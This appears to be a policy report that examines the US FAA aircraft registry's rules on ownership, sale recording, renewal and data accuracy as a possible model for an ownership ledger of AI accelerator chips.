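# The US Aircraft Registry as a Precedent for an AI Accelerator Ownership Ledger

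## What the US aircraft registry is and whom it lists

The US aircraft registry is the official list of civil aircraft in the United States and of the people, companies and public bodies that own them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates civil flying, runs it from an office in Oklahoma City. Anyone who buys an aircraft and intends to fly it sends the sale papers there, under rules that date back to a 1958 act of Congress. The US government therefore has decades of experience trying to track who owns a large number of expensive machines that move around and change hands.

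Some governments may want a similar register for AI accelerators, which are chips built for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in a data centre. An ownership ledger would be an official record of who owns each chip and of every transfer. If governments required buyers and sellers to report every sale, they could learn from the aircraft registry, which has long recorded this information for aircraft. How much they could learn depends largely on the registry's purpose, since Congress did not set it up mainly to catch people hiding their property.

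### What the registry is for

The registry's first job is to meet a requirement of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually known as the Chicago Convention. Every aircraft that flies between countries must carry marks that show its nationality and registration. In the United States, the owner paints an N-number on the aircraft, a mark that begins with the letter N. Annex 7 to the convention sets the basic rules for these marks and the form of the registration certificate, according to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing in which the agency justifies its registration forms to the White House budget office.

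Domestic law makes the treaty duty enforceable. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and Recordation of Aircraft*, a person may operate an aircraft only if it is registered, with a few exceptions such as military aircraft and a reasonable period after a change of owner. This requirement is the main reason owners register. The operator must also show the registration certificate to any federal, state or local police officer who asks.

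Under the U.S. Code (2014), the registration certificate is conclusive evidence of an aircraft's nationality for international purposes, but it is not evidence of ownership in a court case where ownership is in dispute. The FAA registers the aircraft to whoever appears to be the owner from the papers the applicant sent in. If two people later dispute who owns the aircraft, a court can look at those papers, especially the bill of sale, and decide for itself. The aircraft registry therefore differs from the land registers of some countries, where an entry settles who owns a house.

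The Oklahoma City office also records bills of sale, leases and loan agreements so that they are enforceable against third parties. Anyone can consult these documents to check an aircraft's history before buying it. According to the FAA's *Aircraft Registration*, each aircraft's record has three parts, which cover the registered owner, security interests (lenders' claims on the aircraft as collateral) and airworthiness.

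The registry has gained other uses besides these two. In a review of how the system handles personal data, the FAA (2025) lists national defence, accident investigation, help to the police and the mailing of airworthiness directives, which warn owners of a mechanical defect or an unsafe condition in their type of aircraft. Help to the police came fairly late, as Congress did not declare it FAA policy to assist the agencies that enforce drug laws until 1988, thirty years after the act that underlies the registry.

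### How large it is

The registry held 294,221 aircraft in 2018, according to *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. GAO calls the registry the largest civil aviation registry in the world. McCreary and Bulleigh, two lawyers at McAfee & Taft, still give a figure of about 294,000 active aircraft in *USA*, their 2025 guide to the registry. Unofficial counts from May 2026 are higher. The website *Look up any US-registered aircraft* showed 305,179 active aircraft among 311,083 airframes, and another count came to nearly 310,000. Some of the difference may be real growth, and some may only reflect how each site treats lapsed entries.

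These totals exclude military aircraft, as well as drones under 55 pounds, which the FAA registers separately. They include all other aircraft, from powered parachutes to airliners.

In fiscal year 2024, the registry office received 74,431 applications for registration, roughly one for every four aircraft on the list, and 95,727 documents offered as evidence of ownership, according to FAA workload figures. Not all of the applications reflect sales, because owners use the same form to report a new address or revive a cancelled registration.

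### Who may register

GAO found that many foreign as well as American owners prefer the US registry, and so do lenders. They like the FAA's high standards for safety and maintenance and the size of the American aircraft market, and the fee is $5. McCreary and Bulleigh add that a US registration may help a business jet to hold its value. But the registry is not open to everyone who would like to use it. The statute admits four kinds of owner:

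- a citizen of the United States, which can mean a company as well as a person;
- a foreign citizen with lawful permanent residence in the country, whom the FAA calls a resident alien;
- a corporation that does not count as a US citizen but is organised and does business under US or state law, provided that the aircraft is "based and primarily used" in the United States;
- the federal government, or a state, territorial or local one.

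Unless the aircraft belongs to a government, the statute also requires that no foreign country has it on its own register.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when a company is a citizen. For a partnership the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft Registration* has a strict rule: every partner must be an individual US citizen, so a single corporate partner is enough to disqualify it. A corporation has to pass a test with four parts, all of which it must meet:

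1. It is organised under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia or a US territory or possession.
2. Its president is a US citizen, and so are at least two-thirds of its board of directors and other managing officers.
3. US citizens have actual control of it.
4. US citizens own or control at least 75 percent of the voting interest.

A company with a nine-member board therefore needs at least six citizens on it. A clerk could check three of the four parts by counting or by looking up a certificate. But actual control depends on who gives the orders in practice, and a company with enough citizens on its board can still take instructions from somebody abroad. The fourth part applies only to votes, so on its face a foreign investor could supply most of a company's capital as long as citizens kept the votes and the control. Companies with too many foreign votes sometimes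 pass by using a voting trust, which gives those votes to US citizens.

The third category in the statute, the noncitizen corporation, must meet a test of where the aircraft is used instead of the test of control. According to McCreary and Bulleigh, at least 60 percent of the aircraft's flight hours in each six-month period must be within the United States. Only non-stop flights between two points in the country count towards the 60 percent, though emergency and refuelling stops are allowed. The corporation must keep its flight-hour records for three years and show them to the FAA on request. Individuals and limited liability companies (LLCs) cannot use this route, and few corporations do. The FAA received 1,749 flight-hour reports in fiscal 2024, and each aircraft needs two reports a year, which suggests fewer than 900 aircraft.

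GAO found that individuals held 47 percent of aircraft registrations in 2018. Corporations held 22 percent and LLCs 19 percent, so companies were the registered owners of about two in five aircraft. Co-owners held 9 percent, and governments and partnerships held most of the rest. A foreign owner who fits none of the statutory categories commonly places the aircraft in a trust, and a US trustee then registers it.

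A US citizen or company in the business of making or selling aircraft can obtain a dealer certificate, which is valid for one year and covers any aircraft the dealer owns. The dealer can then make test flights and show aircraft to customers without a standard registration certificate for each one. There were 9,864 dealer certificates in 2018.

### Owners, not operators

The registry lists owners. GAO states that the FAA does not intend it to include operators, meaning the people or firms that fly the aircraft or decide where it goes. Even "owner" covers several roles. In simple cases one person fills them all, such as a dentist who buys a small Cessna with her savings and flies it at weekends. For a business jet, different people or firms often fill these roles.

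In a hypothetical case, a bank buys a jet and leases it to Lakeshore Air LLC under a finance lease, a contract that works much like a purchase on credit. The LLC's only member is a surgeon in Chicago who is a US citizen. He uses the jet about once a month and lets a charter company fly it for paying customers the rest of the time.

| Role | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of legal title | Formal owner in law | The bank |
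| Registered owner | Person or entity that the registry names as owner | Lakeshore Air LLC |
| Beneficial owner | Natural person who ultimately owns and controls the aircraft | The surgeon |
| Operator | Whoever runs the flights | The charter company |

The first two rows usually hold the same name. McCreary and Bulleigh point out that the FAA requires registration in the name of the legal owner and does not accept a nominee or agent. But it can treat a lessee under a finance lease as the owner, or a buyer who is paying by instalments while the seller keeps the title. They report that the FAA has recently begun to ask the parties in such deals for an affidavit about the contract's terms.

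Looking up this jet's N-number on the FAA's website shows the LLC's name and address, the aircraft's make, model and serial number, and its registration status, but not the charter company. To reach the charter company, the FAA has to go through the owner. FAA policy requires owners to keep up-to-date information on who operates the aircraft, where the operator is and what kind of flying the aircraft does. GAO notes that the FAA expects certain owners to answer questions within five business days about the operator, the crew and the flights on particular dates. This works when the owner is a real business that answers its mail, but if the owner cannot be reached or does not know who is flying the aircraft, the register gives the FAA no other contact.

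### Who uses the entries

FAA safety inspectors need someone they can contact and hold responsible. If a crack turns up in the wing of one aircraft of a common type, the agency has to warn every owner of that type quickly, so a working address is more useful than a complete account of who is behind a company. A letter to Lakeshore Air is enough if someone there opens it and grounds the jet. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also uses the registry to calculate accident rates. For that purpose, the total number of aircraft matters more than any single owner's name, and aircraft that were scrapped years ago but are still in the registry can distort the rates.

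Buyers read the older documents to check for an unbroken series of sales from the manufacturer to the present seller, and lenders read them to check whether another lender has a prior claim. The FAA says that a careful reading of an aircraft's file will show which liens exist and how they rank. Lenders use the system heavily. They filed 25,216 security documents and 18,252 releases in fiscal 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025). Congress declared in 2004 that the FAA's recording system had served American industry well, in the law implementing the Cape Town Treaty on international aircraft finance. That judgement was about finance, while the harsher audits that came later were about fraud. A bank with a valid claim on the surgeon's jet may have little need for the registry's information about the surgeon, since it will have asked for his accounts before lending.

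Foreign aviation authorities ask the FAA about registration and ownership mostly during a safety investigation, or when an aircraft is moving from one country's register to another's. The aircraft's nationality mark shows them which government to approach, and nationality is the only point on which the US registration certificate is conclusive.

The searchable registry entry often omits the name that police need. Drug agents, customs investigators and the Department of Transportation's inspector general all use the registry to find the natural person who owns and controls an aircraft. A search for the Cessna gives them the dentist's name, but a search for the jet gives them only Lakeshore Air. An LLC that applies for registration must file a statement identifying its members and managers, so the surgeon's name should be in the FAA's papers, provided that whoever signed the statement told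 the truth.

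## How a sale and a new registration are recorded

Suppose the dentist from the earlier example sells her Cessna to a farmer in Kansas on 2 March 2026. No official witnesses the sale, so the FAA learns of it from papers that she and the farmer send to Oklahoma City. The dentist's name stays in the register until an employee there approves the farmer's application.

### The papers and their deadlines

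The dentist signs an aircraft bill of sale. The farmer fills in a registration application and sends it to the registry with the bill of sale and a $5 fee. GAO traces that amount back to 1964. The FAA's rules for applicants, in Part 47 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require nothing else from an ordinary buyer.

The dentist's certificate stops being valid when she transfers the aircraft, so the farmer cannot fly on it. Under the FAA's *Registration required*, a temporary authorisation carried on board can take the place of registration. Once the farmer has sent in his application, he can carry the second copy as this authorisation and fly within the United States until his certificate arrives or the FAA turns him down. The rules do not set a number of days for applying, but he cannot legally fly the aircraft until he does.

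The dentist has 21 days to tell the FAA that her registration has ended. If she holds a paper certificate, she fills in the back and returns it to the registry. If the FAA issued the certificate electronically, she can send an email instead. Her notice and the farmer's application are separate filings, so either can arrive without the other. If only hers arrives, the FAA knows she has sold the aircraft but has no application from a new owner.

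The table follows the sale on the assumption that both of them do everything on time and that the FAA takes about three months.

| Date | What happens | Time limit | Owner shown in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | The dentist signs the bill of sale, and the farmer pays, takes the aircraft and posts his papers | No fixed number of days for the buyer, but he may not fly before he applies | The dentist |
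| 6 March | The registry receives the farmer's papers | None | The dentist |
| 23 March | Last day for the dentist to report that her registration has ended | 21 days after the sale | The dentist |
| 8 June | An examiner approves the application, and the FAA issues a certificate | None in Part 47 | The farmer |
| 30 June 2033 | The farmer's certificate expires unless he renews it | Seven years from the end of the month of issue | The farmer |

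The register shows the wrong owner for 14 weeks, although neither party has missed a deadline. A three-month wait is plausible, since McCreary and Bulleigh say that the FAA may take several weeks or months to process a domestic sale. According to the Piper Owner Society, a club for owners of Piper light aircraft, delays reached 190 days in 2022, when the backlog was at its worst. At that pace, the dentist's name would have stayed in the register until 12 September. If the FAA mailed a warning about a cracked wing in April, the letter would probably go to the dentist, because the farmer's name and address would still be in an unprocessed application in Oklahoma City.

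Registration takes effect on the day the registry decides that the papers meet the requirements, not on the day of the sale, and the certificate shows that day as its date of issue. A paper certificate then took another 7 to 10 business days to arrive by post, according to the FAA's *Electronic Issuance of Aircraft Registration and Dealer Certificates* (2025), the rule that introduced electronic delivery. The farmer can still ask for a paper certificate, and he must carry the certificate in the aircraft either way.

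In 2014, the regulations limited temporary authority to 90 days from the applicant's signature, after which the registry had to send a letter of extension if it had not yet decided (FAA, 2014). The present text has no such limit, but it has a one-year clause that deals with later applications. Once 12 months have passed since the FAA received the first application after the last registered owner's sale, a new application no longer brings temporary authority. McCreary and Bulleigh describe this slightly differently, as the authority lasting up to one year. If the FAA rejected the farmer's application and he tried again in April 2027, he could not fly the Cessna until the certificate came. The clause also prevents a series of buyers from flying one aircraft for years on copies of successive applications.

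### The chain of ownership

The examiner mainly checks that ownership passes without a gap from the last registered owner to the applicant. In a direct sale, a single bill of sale from the dentist to the farmer shows this. If the dentist had sold to a flying club, and the club had sold to the farmer without ever registering, the farmer would need both the dentist's bill of sale to the club and the club's bill of sale to him. The aircraft's file would then include the club's name, even though the club was never a registered owner. Because each buyer depends on the paperwork of earlier buyers, a careful buyer will ask for any missing bill of sale before he pays.

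The rules allow other evidence when a gap has an innocent cause. If the dentist had died, the farmer would need a bill of sale from her executor and a certified copy of the court document appointing the executor. If there were no executor, her heir could sign the bill of sale and swear that he had the right to sell and that, so far as he knew, nobody would apply to administer the estate. More generally, an applicant who has a good reason for lacking the usual evidence may submit an affidavit explaining why, along with any other proof of the transaction he has. The FAA then decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

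A new aircraft has no earlier owner, so its chain of ownership normally begins with a bill of sale from the seller. Someone who builds an aircraft at home submits an affidavit that he built it from parts and owns it. If he used a kit, he also submits a bill of sale from the kit's manufacturer.

Examiners also check how the papers are filled out and signed. The FAA rejects an application if any form is incomplete, if the applicant's name and signature are not the same throughout, or if the signature has no legible printed or typed name with it. McCreary and Bulleigh say that when a company applies, the registry normally accepts the signature of an officer, manager or director, but asks an "authorised signatory" for documents showing their authority. The FAA (2025) reports that it receives 76,440 applications a year and rejects 16,116, or about one in five. It does not break the rejections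 down by cause, but it expected fewer once it stopped requiring original documents, which suggests that at least some had little to do with who owned the aircraft.

By then an owner could upload a scan of an ink-signed bill of sale to the registry's new online system, but the registry would reject it because it required originals. An owner with a digitally signed original had to print and mail it. AOPA's *FAA streamlines aircraft registration* describes how the association, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, pressed for changes and how Congress in 2024 ordered the FAA to complete them. A January 2025 rule ended the requirement for originals of most documents. A month later the NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, quoted McCreary as saying that the FAA had changed the regulations but had not yet put the change into practice.

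### Why the certificate does not prove ownership

An examiner who follows all of these rules still does not know for certain who owns the Cessna. He has a bill of sale that appears to have the dentist's signature, but he did not see her sign, and a good forgery would look much the same to him. This is a sensible reason for the rule in section 44103(c) of title 49 of the U.S. Code that a registration certificate does not settle who owns an aircraft. The FAA adds in its regulations that it does not issue certificates of ownership or endorse any information about ownership on the registration certificate.

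The FAA keeps a file of documents from which other people can draw their own conclusions about who owns an aircraft, although Congress has allowed it to do more. Section 44110 of the U.S. Code lets the agency provide by regulation for ownership information on certificates. Section 44111, which applies to aircraft that are not used to provide air transportation, says that changes to the registry may include "a system of titling aircraft", presumably similar to the titles that American states issue for cars.

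McCreary and Bulleigh describe a court procedure called a quiet title action, in which an owner asks a judge to decide who has which rights in an aircraft. The judge's order can settle those rights, which the registration certificate cannot do. Owners commonly use the procedure to clear old claims, such as a mechanic's lien or a loan agreement that still appears in the file.

### How recording protects a buyer or a lender

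The farmer's bill of sale supports his application and, once the FAA has recorded it, also protects him against third parties. Part 49 of the same title, the FAA's *Recording of Aircraft Titles and Security Documents* (2024), sets out the recording procedure. Sections 44107 and 44108 of the U.S. Code give the recording its legal effect.

Section 44107 sets up the recording system, and section 44108 sets the legal effect of recording. Until someone files the bill of sale for recording, it is valid only against the seller, the seller's heirs and anyone who actually knows about it. Once the FAA records it, it is valid against everyone from the date of filing.

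Counting protection from the filing date matters when the office is slow. The farmer's papers reached Oklahoma City on 6 March, so once the FAA records the bill of sale, his protection runs from that day, even if the recording happens in June. His registration, however, begins only when the examiner approves it. So for most of the spring, the register still lists the dentist as the owner, although the farmer's filing already holds his priority. A buyer or lender who checked only the listed owner could miss the farmer's claim, which is one reason people have someone search the documents before spending a lot of money.

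Suppose instead that the farmer doesn't file the bill of sale, and a week later the dentist sells the Cessna again. The second buyer searches the file, finds only the dentist's name, pays her and files his papers the same day. The farmer can still sue the dentist, because an unfiled bill of sale is valid against the person who signed it. But it isn't valid against a buyer who knew nothing about it, so the farmer would probably lose the aircraft.

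A lender runs a similar risk. If a bank lends the farmer $80,000 against the Cessna and does not file its security agreement, a later lender who does file may have first claim on the aircraft. Filing costs $5 for each airframe, engine or propeller that a document covers, according to McCreary and Bulleigh.

The bank also has a reason to make sure the farmer files. The regulations published by the FAA (2013) restrict who can sign a security agreement for recording. One way to qualify is to have been the owner on the day of signing, as shown by documents recorded at the registry. Another is to be the seller or lessor under a conditional sale, in which the buyer pays by instalments while the seller keeps title. If the farmer's bill of sale never reaches the registry, the bank may be unable to record its loan. A bank will therefore usually want the bill of sale filed before or when it releases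 any money.

Honest parties file to protect their own property, and the government gets an up-to-date list of owners partly as a by-product. This works best when an aircraft is expensive and somebody has borrowed money against it. It works less well when a cheap aircraft is sold for cash between friends, since no bank is involved and the buyer may not worry about a second sale. A buyer who wants to stay out of the record may decide to take the risk, because an unfiled bill of sale is still valid against the seller. The dentist has the least to gain, since she already has her money and recording mostly protects the buyer and the lender. Apart from her legal duty, she has little reason to return the old certificate, and some sellers never do.

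The FAA records bills of sale for airframes and helicopters, but not for engines or propellers. It will record a lender's claim on a large enough engine or propeller, and on spare parts kept by or for a US airline. An engine can therefore have a recorded loan against it without any recorded bill of sale showing who owns it.

### The International Registry

The parties to a sale or loan on a larger aircraft usually also have to consider a second register, the International Registry, which records interests in aircraft and engines online. The Cape Town Convention created it so that a lender could protect its claim in all member countries at once. The convention took effect for the United States on 1 March 2006. Its aircraft protocol covers aeroplanes certified to carry at least eight people including crew, or more than 2,750 kilograms of goods. The dentist's Cessna is too small, but the surgeon's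 business jet would probably qualify.

The United States has made the FAA its entry point to the International Registry, so the parties to a deal on a US aircraft have to go through the FAA first. A bank lending against a jet files a form and the loan agreement with the FAA and receives a unique authorisation code. The parties then use the code to make their entry on the International Registry, and an entry for a US aircraft is not valid without it. They can also register an interest before the deal is complete to reserve a place in line, in which case they have 60 days from filing the form to send the FAA the documents.

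Both sides of a deal must agree to an entry on the International Registry, but no government official has to approve the deal. Under Article 20 of the convention, either the lender or the borrower may register the lender's interest, but only with the other's written consent. The protocol applies the same rule to a seller and buyer who register a sale. The exception is certain claims that arise by law without any agreement, which the creditor can register alone where the country concerned allows it. An entry can be removed only by the person it benefits or with that person's written consent.

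The FAA obtains consent through signatures on the documents filed with it. The farmer could send in his papers without the dentist's help, but she had to sign the bill of sale, just as a borrower has to sign a security agreement. The FAA keeps the document, so a later buyer can read the terms. The International Registry holds only an electronic notice that the interest exists, and anyone who wants to see the contract has to ask the parties for it.

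The two systems also differ on whether it matters that someone knew of an earlier unrecorded interest. Under section 44108, a second buyer who actually knew about the farmer's unfiled purchase could not defeat it by filing first. Article 29 of the convention puts a registered interest ahead of an unregistered one even if the holder of the registered interest knew about the other. This rule is harsher, but courts do not have to determine what the holder knew and when. The International Registry still does not replace the FAA's, because an entry there does not give an aircraft a nationality or allow it to fly.

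### A separate notice to the Treasury

A less familiar provision, section 44109 of the U.S. Code, requires the sale to be reported to the Treasury as well. Anyone with an ownership interest in an aircraft for which the FAA has issued a registration certificate must file a notice with the Secretary of the Treasury within 15 days after a sale, conditional sale or other transfer of that interest. For the dentist, this would mean 17 March, six days before her deadline at the FAA. The provision does not use the word "seller", but it seems to be meant for the seller, whose interest is the one that changes hands.

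Congress added this duty on 27 October 1986 in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act. The notice was to go to the Treasury, probably because the Treasury then ran the Customs Service. The section itself exempts no one, but the Secretary must write guidelines for exempting people or classes of people and may grant exemptions under them. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the 1986 law gave the Treasury 30 days to produce the guidelines, and Congress dropped those words as obsolete when it reorganised the statute in 1994.

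The duty depends on a regulation, since the owner has to file the notice "that the Secretary requires by regulation". Without one, there would be no form to fill in and no list of what to report. It is unclear whether the Treasury ever issued one. The notes to the statute do not mention any, but they mainly cover the history of its wording. Parts 47 and 49 of the FAA's regulations both list the laws on which they rest, and both lists skip section 44109. This is about what one would expect when the notice goes to another department, so it shows only that the FAA does not rely on that section for its own rules.

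If the system existed and people complied with it, the government could compare two independent reports of each sale. A notice at the Treasury with no matching application at the FAA would suggest that the buyer had not applied to register the aircraft. Section 44109 was unchanged in an official copy from April 2026, nearly forty years after Congress passed it, but the text alone is poor evidence that anyone has ever filed a notice.

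### Dealers, urgent flights and moves between countries

The sequence changes if the dentist sells the Cessna to a dealer who plans to resell it. The dealer can fly it under his dealer certificate. According to GAO, the certificate costs $10, extra copies cost $2 each, and the dealer must have an established place of business in the United States. Before flying the Cessna under the certificate, he must send the registry the dentist's bill of sale or other evidence that he owns it, which the registry records without a fee. Manufacturers do not have to send this evidence.

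The dealer can then sell the aircraft without first applying for an ordinary registration in his own name. The FAA (2013) lets the dealer, his agent or employee, or a prospective buyer use the certificate, but only within the United States unless they are delivering the aircraft to a foreign purchaser. When the farmer buys the Cessna, he needs the bill of sale from the dealer. The one from the dentist should already be on file. An inspector who wants to know which aircraft the dealer owns has to look at these bills of sale, because the dealer certificate is not tied to any one aircraft.

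The copy of the application is valid only for flights inside the United States, so a buyer who needs to fly abroad can file a declaration of international operations and ask the FAA for faster processing. McCreary and Bulleigh say that the agency then often processes the papers and issues a temporary certificate, known as a fly wire, within two to four working days. Aircraft arriving from a foreign register get the faster processing automatically. The register may therefore show the wrong owner for a few days if an aircraft is going abroad, but for several months if it stays in the United States.

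Most of the evidence in a domestic sale comes from the buyer and the seller, but an import also requires evidence from third parties. Besides providing a bill of sale from the foreign seller or other proof of ownership, the applicant must show that the foreign registration has ended or is invalid. The applicant can do this with a final judgment from a court in that country or a statement from the official in charge of the foreign register, giving the official's name and title and the aircraft's make, model and serial number. If the country has joined the Cape Town Convention or the older Geneva Convention on rights in aircraft, the applicant may also have to show that creditors with claims on the aircraft have been paid or have agreed to the move.

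Exports work in roughly the opposite order. The owner asks the FAA in writing to cancel the registration, identifies the aircraft and names the country to which it is going. He also has to deal with anyone who has a claim on it:

- for an aircraft outside the Cape Town Convention, he submits evidence that each holder of a recorded right has received satisfaction or has consented;
- for an aircraft under the convention, he submits the same evidence for rights recorded before the convention took effect for the United States;
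- he certifies in writing that the holders of registered interests that rank ahead of his own have consented to the cancellation, or that those interests no longer exist.

Lenders on larger aircraft often want control over whether the aircraft can leave the US register. The owner can give a lender an irrevocable deregistration and export request authorisation, which lets the lender take the aircraft off the register, for example after the owner stops paying. Once this document is on file, the FAA will accept a cancellation request only from the party the document authorises, so the owner cannot move the aircraft to another country's register without the lender's knowledge. After cancelling the registration, the FAA notifies the destination country. If an aircraft goes onto a foreign register, its former US owner has 21 days to report the change.

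An aircraft's N-number can also change without a change of owner. According to McCreary and Bulleigh, the FAA takes six to eight weeks to process a request for a new number, and the owner then has a year to paint it on the aircraft. The owner must return a signed form within five days of painting it. In the meantime, the owner carries a copy of the FAA's authorisation and the old certificate, which together are valid for up to 120 days. Anyone tracing an aircraft through several sales also needs its make, model and serial number, because its N-number may have changed recently.

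### What the owner never has to report

In an ordinary sale, the farmer does not have to state on any of the papers who will fly the Cessna, where he will keep it or what he will use it for. He can move it to an airfield 600 miles away and lend it to his brother for crop surveys without filing anything new. He must report a change in his mailing address within 30 days, and if he uses a post office box, he must also give his physical address and report any change in that.

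A few filings contain some of this information. Noncitizen corporations that qualify by their US flight hours must report those hours, a declaration of international operations shows a plan to fly abroad, and an export request names a country. But these filings apply to special cases, and none shows where an aircraft is on a given day.

An aircraft can leave the United States permanently and keep its entry. The application asks for a physical address, but McCreary and Bulleigh say that the FAA does not currently require a US one. They also warn that if a sale results in an aircraft being based abroad for a year or more, the parties may have to file export information electronically, even though the aircraft stays on the US register. They say that people in the trade have often overlooked this. The filing falls under export and trade rules that the Commerce Department administers, and it does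 not change the aircraft's entry in Oklahoma City.

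## How records go out of date and what renewal corrects

A registry entry may be accurate when an examiner approves it, but it stays accurate only if the owner reports each change, and many owners never do. The FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the rule written to correct the records, reported that about one-third of the 357,000 aircraft records were wrong and listed causes that were mostly ordinary neglect.

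### How an honest entry goes wrong

Suppose the farmer who bought the dentist's Cessna sells it to a neighbour for cash in 2028. The neighbour never applies for a new registration and the farmer forgets to report the sale, so the register still lists the farmer as the owner. If the farmer dies instead, his children may leave the Cessna in a barn for years before any of them notifies the registry in Oklahoma City. If he moves house, his name is still right but his mail goes to the old address. If he breaks the aircraft up for parts, he has little reason to report it, and the register continues to list an aircraft that no longer exists.

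Exports should be better documented, since the new country will normally want evidence that the US registration has ended. But nobody asks for that evidence if the aircraft is never registered abroad.

The FAA estimated that about 241,000 aircraft were active in 2010, so many of the registry's bad entries were probably for aircraft that had stopped flying. Unreported sales are more dangerous than these entries. If a farmer sells a Cessna to a neighbour and the sale isn't reported, the neighbour is flying the plane but would miss any safety warning sent to the farmer.

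When FAA staff suspect that an entry is wrong, they cannot change it unless the owner authorises the change. They look for newer addresses in pilots' files, the Postal Service's change-of-address database and returned surveys, and then write to the owner to ask which address is right.

### Why asking owners to report did not work

The FAA had required regular reports from owners for most of the previous forty years. From March 1970 to January 1978, every owner had to file one each year. From April 1980, an owner had to report if three years had passed without certain kinds of activity on the aircraft's record. Owners who ignored either requirement risked losing their registration certificates.

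Many owners replied, but the Postal Service returned a large number of the forms as undeliverable, and other owners never answered. The FAA had no effective way to follow up on these cases. It eventually told owners on the form that they need not return it if nothing had changed. After that, the agency could not tell whether an owner who didn't reply had nothing to report or had died.

Revoking the certificate did not solve the problem either. The revocation order often went to the same bad address and came back undelivered. A new owner might still be flying the aircraft under its old N-number, so the FAA kept the entry to avoid assigning that number to a second aircraft. This precaution was sensible, but it kept many of the entries the FAA had most reason to doubt in the registry.

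About 17,000 aircraft had also been listed as "Sale Reported" for more than six months, because the FAA had heard of a sale but no buyer had completed a new registration. These aircraft's registrations had ended, but the FAA had no standard for deciding when to cancel their N-numbers.

### The 2010 re-registration

Certificates had no expiry date until the 2010 rule, which set every certificate issued before 1 October 2010 to expire. If an owner did not respond, the FAA would now cancel the entry.

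The agency spread the work over three years by using the month in which it had issued each certificate, whatever the year. Certificates from any March expired on 31 March 2011, those from any April on 30 June 2011, and so on until the February certificates expired on 31 December 2013. For an aircraft in the March group, the procedure was as follows:

1. Around 1 October 2010, the FAA sent the owner a reminder with a code for filing online.
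2. From 1 November to 31 January, the owner could re-register for $5. Owners with nothing to change could do it online, while those with a new address or other correction had to use paper.
3. The FAA sent a second reminder to anyone who had not filed by the end of January. The remaining two months gave it time to process applications and post new certificates.
4. On 31 March 2011, the old certificate expired. An owner who had missed the date could not fly until he had applied for registration again.
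5. The FAA waited 30 days for late papers to surface. If it had a good address, it then wrote to the owner, who had 60 days to reserve the N-number or apply to register the aircraft. If it had no good address, it waited at least 90 days from the expiry date.
6. An examiner cancelled the N-number. Unless the owner had reserved it, nobody could use that number for five years.

The five-year hold on cancelled numbers addressed an old worry that two aircraft could share a number, since some aircraft with cancelled registrations might still be flying. Police agencies had asked that the numbers stay out of use so that unregistered aircraft would be easier to spot.

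The rule also let the FAA cancel a sold aircraft's N-number six months after the agency learned of the sale if no buyer had applied for registration, or twelve months after a buyer applied if neither that buyer nor a later applicant had met the requirements. Once an aircraft was re-registered, its owner had to renew the registration every three years.

The proposal drew 94 comments, many hostile. Some owners complained that the FAA was punishing people who obeyed the rules, and suggested fining those who ignored the old report due every three years. The agency answered that it could already penalise them, but its difficulty was with owners it could not find. Lenders feared that an expired registration might endanger their claims, but the FAA said that expiry does not change who owns an aircraft or affect the interests recorded against it.

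One commenter suggested sending the reminders to lenders, lessees and operators as well. The FAA refused because it would have had to search each aircraft's file for these parties and keep a second set of addresses up to date. The objection is reasonable, although a lender with money at stake is more likely to answer a letter than an owner who has sold the aircraft.

The FAA compared three renewal periods before it settled on three years. Its forecasts cover 20 years, with costs in 2007 dollars:

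| Option | Cost over 20 years | Forecast error rate | Aircraft with wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old three-yearly report | $8.4 million | 36.5% | 132,100 |
| Re-register, then renew every 7 years | $7.5 million | 21.7% | 68,900 |
| Re-register, then renew every 5 years | $13.8 million | 12.5% | 37,600 |
| Re-register, then renew every 3 years | $29.9 million | 5.7% | 18,800 |

The three-year option cost about $22.4 million more than the seven-year one and was expected to prevent about 50,000 more wrong records. That is roughly $22 a year for each wrong record avoided, which is cheap compared with the price of an aircraft. But owners bore most of the cost and got little of the benefit.

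The number of entries the FAA finally cancelled is harder to establish. Before the exercise began, the agency expected owners to re-register about 245,000 aircraft, which implied that it would remove about 112,000 entries. GAO counted 294,221 aircraft in 2018, about 63,000 fewer than in 2010, but the difference is a net change, because new aircraft joined the register while the FAA was removing old entries. If the forecast had been right, and about 3,400 new aircraft had registered each year as the FAA also expected, the 2018 total would have been closer to 272,000. Perhaps more owners re-registered than the agency expected, or perhaps some out-of-date entries remained.

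FAA officials and some people in the industry told GAO that renewal had improved the data. It had prompted owners to update their addresses and had also brought in reports of old sales, new registrations from the buyers, and cancellations for aircraft that owners had scrapped or exported.

### From three years to seven

Owners' groups persuaded Congress that the three-year cycle was too onerous for private operators, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Aircraft Re-Registration Period*. In 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to start a rulemaking to extend registration to seven years for noncommercial general aviation, which roughly means private flying.

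The FAA then found that it could not carry out the order as written, because the registry does not record whether an aircraft is used commercially or privately. In a notice to the industry, the FAA said it would therefore give all aircraft seven years from 23 January 2023. This gave airliners the longer period too, although Congress had not asked for that. The NBAA (2022) welcomed the change as more convenient and efficient for business aircraft owners.

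GAO had warned in 2020, before the change took effect, that a seven-year period could reduce the benefits of renewal for data quality, but it did not estimate by how much. Ten years earlier, the FAA had forecast that the error rate under seven-year renewal would be almost four times the rate under three-year renewal. That forecast was one of the agency's reasons for rejecting the seven-year period, which it later adopted.

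The FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2022) also extended certificates that were already valid. A certificate due to expire at the end of February 2023 would last until the end of February 2027. If the FAA applied this to every valid certificate, almost no ordinary renewals fell due between early 2023 and early 2027, so the registry went about four years without its main routine check on old entries.

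The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration expiration and renewal* allows the agency to require a complete form from an owner before the expiry date if the registration information is inaccurate. But this only works if someone notices the error and the agency can reach the owner.

### How long an unreported sale stays hidden

The longer renewal period leaves honest mistakes uncorrected for longer. Suppose an owner mistakenly fails to report a sale, the sale is equally likely to happen at any point in a renewal period of T years, and the next renewal always exposes it. A sale t years into the period stays hidden for T − t years, so the average delay is T/2. That is 1.5 years when T is 3, and 3.5 years when T is 7.

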